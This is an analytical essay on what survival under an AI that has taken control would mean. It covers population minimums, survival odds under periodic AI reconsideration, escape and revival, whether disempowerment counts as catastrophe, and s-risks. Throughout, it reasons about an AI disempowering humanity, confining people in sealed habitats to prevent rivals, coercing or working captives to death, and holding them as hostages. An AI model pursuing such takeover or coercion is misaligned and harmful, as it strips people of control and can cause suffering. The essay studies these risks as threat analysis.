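The anthropologist Cameron Smith wanted interstellar travellers to arrive with at least 10,000 breeders, about the size of the breeding populations in which humans evolved. He estimated that this would take 14,000 to 44,000 founders. *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (Smith, 2014) recommended 40,000 people, including 23,400 breeders, so that the population would stay healthy for five generations and survive one severe catastrophe. In simulations by his colleague William Gardner-O'Kearny, about 2,000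 people could survive for some centuries, but Smith did not consider that enough.

Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, simulated a 6,300-year voyage 100 times for each crew size. Women could have children only between the ages of 32 and 40, relatives could not have children together, and births stopped whenever the ship was 90% full. About half of the voyages failed with a crew of 25 men and 25 women, and none failed with a crew of 98, though 100 successes can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 3%. The model leaves out genetic mutation and several other processes that matter over thousands of years, and Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit.

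Their results also show that the birth rate can matter more than the number of founders. When women had an average of two children regardless of how many people were aboard, a crew of 14,000 died out after about 1,300 years. This was too few children because some people were infertile or died young. Captives might choose to have even fewer children.

In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, Turyshev (2026) argues that nobody can defend a particular number of founders without knowing how they are related and who has children. Keeping inbreeding below 5% for 40 generations takes about 390 effective breeders, and keeping it below 1% takes about 1,990. He doesn't regard either limit as a proven safety threshold.

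A research sample of a few dozen people falls below all these estimates. A breeding reserve of several hundred is large enough only if someone controls who has children and when. Cotra's few thousand workers might last for centuries without that control, but they are far fewer than Smith recommends. Lee's tens of millions would easily be enough.

An AI could sustain a much smaller group by choosing which people have children together and by storing frozen sperm and embryos. Turyshev accepts that such a store can add genetic variety without adding people, but it can't replace pregnancy, childcare or the equipment needed to use it. Such a group would depend on the AI in every generation.

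### How long the arrangement would last

Suppose the AI reconsiders once a century and ends the arrangement with probability *p* each time. The chance that people last *n* centuries is then

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

| Centuries | *p* = 1% | *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% |

With *p* at 10%, humans probably wouldn't last 700 years. With *p* at 1%, they would have an even chance of lasting nearly 7,000.

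Because we don't know *p*, we have to calculate the chance of survival for each possible value, then average the results, weighted by how likely each value is. If 1% and 10% are equally likely, the chance of lasting 100 centuries is about 18%, halfway between the two results in the table. Averaging *p* first, to 5.5%, wrongly gives only 0.35%. The chance of long-term survival depends mostly on how likely *p* is to be very low.

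The formula also treats the outcome of each review as random and independent of the others. A real AI that considered the same question again with the same goals and information would probably reach the same answer. It would be more likely to change its mind because of new information or technology, which is why usefulness is a poor basis for lasting survival. Better robots and simulations make people less valuable as workers and research subjects. Each improvement brings the AI closer to finding that people are no longer worth the resources needed to keep them.

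If *p* starts at 1% and doubles every century, people have only an 18% chance of lasting seven centuries, compared with 93% if it stays at 1%. *p* would reach 100% in the eighth century. The need for human labour would probably decline much faster. Lee's median forecast is that AI will be self-sufficient within 50 years, so even on his view that need is more likely than not to end before the first review.

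If an AI valued keeping people for its own sake, improvements in its machines would not give it a reason to abandon them. It would also have a reason to protect this goal, because a future version that stopped caring might let people die. It could then keep people for as long as its goals lasted. If *p*, the chance that the arrangement ends in a given century, started at 1% and halved every century as the AI became more stable, the chance that the arrangement never ended would be about 98%.

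People could also get more resources as the AI grew. Turchin calculates that if an AI controlled a galaxy and gave humanity a millionth of its resources, humanity would have the energy of about 100,000 stars. But the AI's goals might change, or it might replace humans with something it liked better, as Soares expects. Another AI could also defeat it.

### Compared with humans who keep control

Humans who keep control of their future could still go extinct. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000 every year, they would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long. The annual risk is therefore almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, and probably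 below 1 in 87,000. It is probably below 1 in 870,000 if the 2-million-year record of the whole genus *Homo* is a fair guide.

If the natural extinction risk is 1 in 87,000 a year, humanity has an 89% chance of surviving it for another 10,000 years. At 1 in 870,000, the chance is 99%. Only a species that has survived can make this calculation, so its record may make the risk look lower than it was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias and found that it would usually make little difference. The review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites another concern, Seth Baum's warning that modern civilisation may be fragile in ways earlier humans were not.

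The risks from human technology are probably much larger, but there is no long record from which to estimate them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe in the next century, including 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. (An existential catastrophe can leave people alive if it permanently ruins their prospects.) If the AI risk is independent of the others, the chance from everything else is

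1 − (5/6 ÷ 9/10) ≈ 7%

If that risk stayed the same every century, humanity would have a 46% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for 1,000 years. Ord gives his estimates as rough orders of magnitude, and Thorstad has argued that those for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high.

Other forecasts are lower. In a 2022 tournament, experts gave a median 6% chance of extinction by 2100, including extinction caused by AI, and superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting shorter-term events, gave 1%, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. *The Extinction Tournament* explains that any fall in the world's population below 5,000 also counted as extinction, so humanity would count as extinct even if an AI kept 1,000 people in perfect health for a million years.

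On survival alone, people kept by an AI that firmly valued them might do better than people who kept control, because the AI could deflect asteroids and prevent humans from making dangerous weapons. People kept because they were useful would probably do much worse. Captives could also do little to reduce their own risks, unlike humans in control.

### Escape

If people were spread across a livable Earth, some might escape an AI that was still weak. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins point out that humans live in so many environments that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill nearly all of them and leave the rest unable to support themselves or have children. But an AI could pursue survivors, which most catastrophes don't do. A group of 50 that escaped might still die out within a few centuries unless it found other people.

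Escaping from a space habitat would be far harder, because the people would need another habitat to go to. Turyshev thinks settlements that depend on supplies from Earth are achievable, but says nobody can yet put a date on a fully independent one. It also isn't known whether people can have healthy pregnancies and children in low gravity. A rotating habitat could avoid that problem, but at two turns a minute it would need a radius of 224 metres to match Earth's gravity, and captives could hardly build something that large in secret.

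### If the AI left or failed

Survivors might repopulate the Earth if the AI disappeared. In Euronews' *How many humans would it take to keep our species alive* (2018), Marin says that 98 people could carry enough genetic diversity to rebuild humanity after a disaster. Smith replies that a genetic minimum doesn't account for survivors having to find food, avoid disease and stay together, and that they would have no computer program to match them into couples.

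If they managed this and their population then grew by 1% a year, 1,000 people would become eight billion in about 1,600 years, and 10 million would do so in about 670. But keeping up that rate for so long would require farmland, medicine and peace.

An AI that settled space might have little further interest in the Earth, but it would probably leave machines behind to collect the Sun's energy. If its industry had overheated the planet and then stopped, the waste heat would fade. But crops and animals would not return unless somebody had preserved them, so a shelter meant to let people repopulate the Earth would have to protect those as well as the people.

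If the AI failed suddenly, people on a livable Earth would have time to adapt. They might struggle to run its factories, especially if they had only followed its instructions, but they could grow food. People in a sealed habitat would have much less time. Turyshev calculates that 1,000 people in 100,000 cubic metres of air would push carbon dioxide from a low level to the top of his chosen operating range in about 16 hours if the removal equipment stopped. Over longer periods, his reference settlement needs 1.8 tonnes of new and replacement equipment per person each year, including enough for 1% growth. Medicines would also expire. Of the 91 International Space Station medicines with shelf-life records, 54 had a labelled life of three years or less, although expired drugs can still work.

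The chance of recovery depends at least as much on where the survivors are as on how many there are. An AI trying to prevent people from building a rival would have good reason to keep them in the sealed habitat, where they would be easiest to control and least able to survive without the AI.

### Revival from storage

Nobody has revived a frozen person or recreated one from a brain scan. Frozen embryos regularly grow into healthy children, but only if a woman carries the pregnancy. If an AI stored embryos and left nobody alive, it would need an artificial womb and some way to raise the children before it could bring humans back.

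Storage does have one advantage, which is that it can wait. As Turchin points out, bringing people back may take a smaller share of an AI's resources in the distant future. Suppose that each century there is a chance *r* that the AI revives them and a chance *p* that it loses or destroys the store. If both are small, the chance that it ever revives them is roughly

*r* / (*r* + *p*)

If the chance of losing the data (*p*) and the chance of reviving people from it (*r*) are both 1% in a given period, the chance that people are revived before the data is lost is about half. If *r* is only 0.1%, it is about 9%. An AI could keep *p* very low by storing several copies, which would take up almost no space. But it would need a reason to revive anyone, and if it wanted only the information in people's brains, it could read the records and leave them in storage forever.

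## Would surviving under an AI's control be better than extinction?

Whether surviving under an AI's control is better than extinction depends partly on whose interests count. One could consider only the people alive when the AI takes over, the generations born later in captivity, or the whole long-term future, including what humans might have done if they had kept control.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a related distinction between a person-affecting perspective, which counts the interests of existing people, and an impersonal perspective, which also counts those of every future generation that might exist, depending on what we do now. The impersonal perspective includes both captives' descendants and the people who would have lived in a free future, but an AI could give the descendants good lives while preventing the free future.

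The table compares four possible outcomes with extinction. It assumes that the workforce is tens of millions of people whom the AI forces to work until machines replace them, and that everyone else dies. It also assumes that people on the space station live well.

| Outcome | People alive now | Later generations in captivity | Long-term future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperous population without power | Much better | Much better | Slightly better |
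| Coerced workforce | Better only for workers whose lives are worth living | Little difference if few are born | Almost no difference |
| A thousand people in a space station | Almost no difference | Better, if the station lasts | Almost no difference |
| Population kept in suffering | Worse | Much worse | Worse, depending on its size |

If an AI chose a thousand people at random, each person alive today would have a 1 in 8 million chance of a place on the station. With 80-year lives, the station would need 12 or 13 births a year to keep its population steady. At that rate, it would take 640 million years for as many people to have lived there as are alive now. A prosperous population of eight billion with the same lifespans would have that many births in 80 years.

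Counting only existing people can lead to surprising conclusions. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it now rather than never increases life expectancy if

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

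which is true for any *x* below about 97%. He presents this as one perspective among several, and goes on to consider whether waiting would make the launch safer.

In this calculation, every failure kills everyone immediately. If a failed launch instead gave people the equivalent of *k* good years each on average, the condition would become

*(1 − x) × 1,400 + x × k > 40*

| What happens if the launch fails | *k* | Launching increases expected good years if the chance of failure is below |
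|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 0 | 97.1% |
| Half of humanity dies, and the rest live another 40 years | 20 | 98.6% |
| Everyone lives another 1,400 good years without power | 1,400 | 100% |
| Everyone suffers for 1,400 years, as badly as a good life is good | −1,400 | 48.6% |

The threshold barely changes if half of humanity survives. By this standard, a prosperous population without power does as well as it would after a successful launch, because control has no value in itself. Prolonged suffering changes the result far more than death does, so a small risk of it could matter more than a good chance of ordinary survival.

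### Why losing control can count as a catastrophe

Bostrom introduced the idea of existential risk in 2002, defining it as any threat that would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Ord likewise defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or a permanent dystopia.

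The reasoning is that the people alive today may be a tiny fraction of everyone who could ever live. If humans keep control, later generations can correct mistakes, settle other planets and build societies much better than ours. If an AI permanently takes that control away, most of that future is lost even if nobody dies.

It is hard to say whether a prosperous population without power would be living in a dystopia. Ord describes a dystopia as a civilisation "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value", which doesn't seem to describe a world of healthy people with interesting lives. Yet he also allows for dystopias that most of their inhabitants want. By the long-term standard, the prosperous world can count as a catastrophe because the future could have been much better.

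In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) groups permanent disempowerment with extinction, as futures with roughly zero value. He also thinks that even a "common-sense utopia", a society like ours without its worst flaws and with plenty of whatever makes life good, might be only slightly better than today's world when compared with the best futures humans could achieve.

If the value of a future is proportional to the resources people control, keeping people alive under an AI's control preserves very little of the value that extinction would destroy. On Ord's figures, the Sun is one of about 10²¹ reachable stars, and even the energy of 100,000 stars, as in Turchin's example, is only 1 part in 10¹⁶ of the total.

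The result is very different if each extra star adds less value than the one before. Suppose that every tenfold increase in the number of stars adds the same amount of value. Going from one star to 10²¹ takes 21 such increases, and going from one to 100,000 takes five, so Turchin's allocation would recover about a quarter of the value. Someone who thinks that galaxies full of people aren't much better than one flourishing planet could put the share even higher.

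Even without an AI takeover, humans might waste most of their potential. MacAskill expects a future that avoids catastrophe to be less than 10% as good as it could be. If he is right, a takeover would lose less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, though keeping humans in a habitat still wouldn't recover much of the lost value.

The AI's own civilisation might have value too, for instance if its machines were conscious and enjoyed their existence. That could make a takeover less bad, but it barely affects whether survival under the AI is better than extinction, because the AI would build nearly the same civilisation whether or not humans survived.

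### What most people care about

A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* objects that most people care far more about whether they, their families and their society will die than about who controls the universe. The commenter argues that the claim that nearly everyone would die, if false, could mislead people who care less about distant galaxies, and compares it to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill everyone.

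Soares replies that he mainly cares about making the future of the physical universe wonderful. He agrees that he shouldn't say humanity will die if he means it will be confined to the Solar System with primitive technology, but he thinks such confinement is unlikely. The commenter answers that neither restriction is necessary, since an AI could give survivors more with very little loss to itself.

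Soares also doubts that people mainly want pleasant lives for themselves and those they love. He thinks many who say they do would change their minds if they thought about it carefully.

*The psychology of existential risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) provides some evidence for both sides. It reports on 2,507 members of the British and American public and British students. They thought humanity should prevent extinction, but did not find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate harm to others rather than the long-term consequences. But participants did find extinction uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future.

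The commenter seems right about most people's first reaction, and Soares may be right that describing a wonderful future can change it. But people who want that future may still care more about their children, and these questions were not about surviving under an AI.

Someone who cares about the long term can also care about people alive now. MacAskill allows that we may have special obligations to them. In the thread under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says he cares a lot about building an excellent civilisation, but he also says a chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%.

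A December 2025 poll on the Effective Altruism Forum asked readers to choose the mildest outcome they would call "doom". The options included mass suffering, extinction, a thousand people in a space station forever, and a peaceful AI takeover after which human welfare rose quickly. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not consider disempowerment to be doom.

Even if those 21 people had been a random sample, the true share could easily have been anywhere from 60% to 92%. They were also volunteers from a community with an unusual interest in the far future, so the poll can't show what most people think. Even people worried about AI disagree about what "doom" means. One person wrote that a peaceful takeover would still count as doom if the AI prevented humans from settling space, because so much long-term value would be lost. Another objected that several of the options weren't stable, since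 powerless people who were in the way would end up dead.

### When good treatment pays

An AI that keeps people only because they are useful has reason to give them only the conditions that make them useful. It will treat them better when the added usefulness is worth more than the resources required.

Farmers, for example, sometimes argue that the pursuit of profit protects animals, because healthy, calm animals gain weight more efficiently. Lusk, in *Are animal welfare and profits well aligned*, says this is partly true. Lusk and Norwood (2011), in *Animal welfare economics*, find that producers won't maximise animal welfare even if it is highly correlated with output, partly because a farmer earns money from the whole herd and can gain by crowding more animals into the same space.

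The same could happen in a human habitat. In this invented example, each person needs 1 unit of upkeep and works better with more room.

| People in the habitat | Output per person | Total output | Output after upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 150 | 8 | 1,200 | 1,050 |
| 200 | 6 | 1,200 | 1,000 |

Suppose people are happiest and most productive when there are 100 of them, but the AI gains most from 150. It would stop short of 200 because the extra crowding would reduce its gain. NZIER, a New Zealand economic research institute, describes a similar limit in farming, beyond which worse conditions harm the animals so much that productivity falls. It also thinks that probably no commercial farm operates at the point best for the animals.

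How hard an AI would work people depends on how difficult they are to replace. Suppose a well-treated worker produces 10 units a year for 40 years, while one the AI drives to exhaustion produces 15 units a year but lasts only 10 years. If recruiting and training a replacement costs *R* units, the AI's average yearly gain is

*10 − R/40* with good treatment

*15 − R/10* with harsh treatment

Treating a worker well leaves the AI better off only if *R* is more than about 67 units. An AI would therefore have a reason to look after an experienced chip engineer but might work a cleaner to death.

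If the AI needs workers for only 10 years, however, it has no need to replace anyone, and it gets 150 units from each worker by treating them harshly and 100 by treating them well. It would therefore gain by exhausting even an engineer it could not replace. So if Cotra is right that human labour will soon become unnecessary, the AI has less reason to protect its workers' health than if Lee is right that it will need them for decades.

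An AI would have less reason to treat workers harshly if they could respond with sabotage, or if their job required care that was hard to check. Harsh treatment would be easier to impose on people who wore cameras and took every instruction from the AI.

Other uses of people would lead to different living conditions. Someone studying ordinary human behaviour would want people to live fairly normal lives, while someone studying famine might starve them. People in a breeding reserve would need to be fertile, but not happy. If people were kept to restart the AI after a machine failure, they would be most useful if they wanted to restart it, which is a strong reason to treat them well. Matolcsi's simulators would give the full reward only if people lived freely, so an AI seeking it would have to provide more than food and shelter.

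### Livestock, horses and slavery

Some of the reasons to treat farm animals well depend on human customers and farmers. *Animal welfare and efficient farming* lists lower mortality, better health and better products among the financial benefits. These could matter to an AI with human workers. But the paper also lists higher prices from consumers and greater job satisfaction for farmers. An AI would get neither unless someone paid it to treat people well or it enjoyed doing so.

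Farm animals are a poor comparison in other ways. Farmers want most of them for their meat, milk or eggs, while an AI would mostly want people for what they can do or tell it. Unlike farm animals, people can also organise a strike or hide a fault in a machine. That could lead an AI to offer better conditions, or to control people much more tightly than farmers control cows.

An AI could also change people to suit the conditions it keeps them in. *Animal welfare and efficient farming* suggests that advances in genetics might reduce the conflict between animal welfare and production. An AI could similarly breed people who didn't mind captivity. They might suffer less, but their lives would be good only if contentment is enough to make a life good.

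Even an AI that wanted to preserve humans for their own sake might alter them, as Soares expects. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, suggests that such an AI might create humans who never felt lonely or had no music. People are selective about nature too, protecting pandas but neglecting unappealing species such as the giant earwig. These are guesses about a strange mind, but they show how preserving a species can conflict with letting its members live as they wish.

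Working horses resemble human workers more than livestock do, because their owners need them healthy enough to work. A farmer has a practical reason to feed and shoe a horse that pulls a plough, but not to keep it comfortable once it can no longer work. Owners treat pet horses well out of affection rather than usefulness. Many owners of working horses were fond of them too, so usefulness may not fully explain any good treatment those horses received.

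Slavery is the most direct evidence of how people who are useful but powerless get treated. On many Caribbean sugar plantations, deaths outnumbered births for long periods, and owners bought replacements from slave ships. In the United States, which banned the import of enslaved people from 1808, the enslaved population grew to nearly four million by 1860. This fits the idea that owners have more reason to keep people alive when replacements are scarce. But births had exceeded deaths there well before the ban, and disease and the brutal work of growing sugar also explain much of the difference.

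The growth in numbers did not mean that people were living well. Owners in the United States still whipped enslaved people and sold their children. An AI might likewise want a healthy, growing workforce while denying people nearly everything that makes life worthwhile.

Captivity under an AI could be shorter or worse than slavery was. Slaveholders expected to need labour indefinitely, whereas an AI might soon replace its workers with machines. Enslaved people could sometimes escape and had allies who fought for abolition, but captives of an AI that ruled the world might have nowhere to go and nobody to help them. The AI could also watch them constantly.

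### Outcomes worse than extinction

Some lives contain so much suffering that it would have been better for the person to die sooner. If an AI kept a population alive in such conditions, survival would be worse for those people than extinction. The largest cases are called s-risks, which MacAskill defines as risks of astronomical amounts of suffering. He says preventing them might be the top priority, depending on a person's values and on what can be done.

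An AI that didn't care about people would have no reason to hurt them as an end in itself. But it might put them through painful work or experiments that served its goals, or leave them in pain because relieving it would use resources. It could also hurt people to put pressure on someone who cared about them.

One reader of the 2023 open letter on LessWrong worried that asking an AI to preserve humanity might reduce the risk of extinction but increase the risk of suffering. The reader doubted that the letter's arguments would encourage an AI to give people lives worth living, though they weren't confident that asking would change either risk. This is a strong objection to arguments based on option value, because an AI can keep its options open equally well whether people are happy or miserable.

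This objection is weaker against arguments that attach conditions to a reward. The letter promises kind treatment to an AI that treats humanity with respect, and Matolcsi asks that people be allowed to live freely. But offering a reward for human survival shows an AI that someone values humans, which makes them useful as hostages. An offer would be safer if the AI received nothing for keeping people in conditions worse than death, and if those making the offer refused to reward threats.

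Another reply is that keeping people in decent conditions would use only a tiny share of a mature AI's resources. But the AI would have a reason to use even that share only if it cared at least slightly about how people feel, or if a reward depended on how they feel.

Whether persuading an AI to keep people is worth the risk depends on how often they would suffer and for how long. Suppose that without persuasion everyone dies at once. With it, people usually get 40 more good years, but with probability *y* they suffer for 1,400 years. If a year of suffering is as bad as a good year is good, persuasion helps people alive now only if

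*(1 − y) × 40 > y × 1,400*

which means that *y* must be below about 2.8%. If good lives would also last 1,400 years, the limit rises to 50%. It falls again for anyone who thinks intense suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness.

An AI that kept humans only as workers would have little reason to keep them alive in misery for centuries after it stopped needing their work. The danger of prolonged misery seems greater if the AI holds humans as hostages or has a strange preference about them, because better machines wouldn't necessarily remove those reasons for keeping humans alive. Nobody has a good estimate of *y* for any of these cases.

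### Would more lives make captivity better?

An AI might let its captives have many children, but this wouldn't obviously improve the outcome, even if the children's lives were worth living. Suppose one habitat holds 1,000 people with excellent lives, each worth 50 units of welfare, and another holds 100,000 people with lives barely worth living, each worth 1 unit.

| How to value a population | 1,000 excellent lives | 100,000 lives barely worth living |
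|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Average welfare | 50 | 1 |
| Total welfare above 5 units per life | 45,000 | −400,000 |

If total welfare is what matters, the crowded habitat is better. On this view, for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the "repugnant conclusion" in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

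Using average welfare avoids that conclusion but leads to another strange one. If 1,000 captives each have a welfare of −10, adding 1,000 people at −5 raises the average to −7.5, even though every new person has a life not worth living. Total welfare falls from −10,000 to −15,000, which seems to describe the change better.

Counting only welfare above a threshold, such as 5 units, also avoids the repugnant conclusion. But on this view, a life worth 1 unit makes the world worse, even though the person living it is glad to be alive.

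Many people think that creating a miserable life is bad, while creating a happy one is neutral in itself. On that view, if a thousand people live well in a space station, having descendants who also live well doesn't make the outcome better. Later generations can only make captivity worse, by including lives that aren't worth living. By contrast, someone who judges outcomes by total welfare could prefer even a bleak station to extinction, as long as its inhabitants' lives were, on balance, just worth living.
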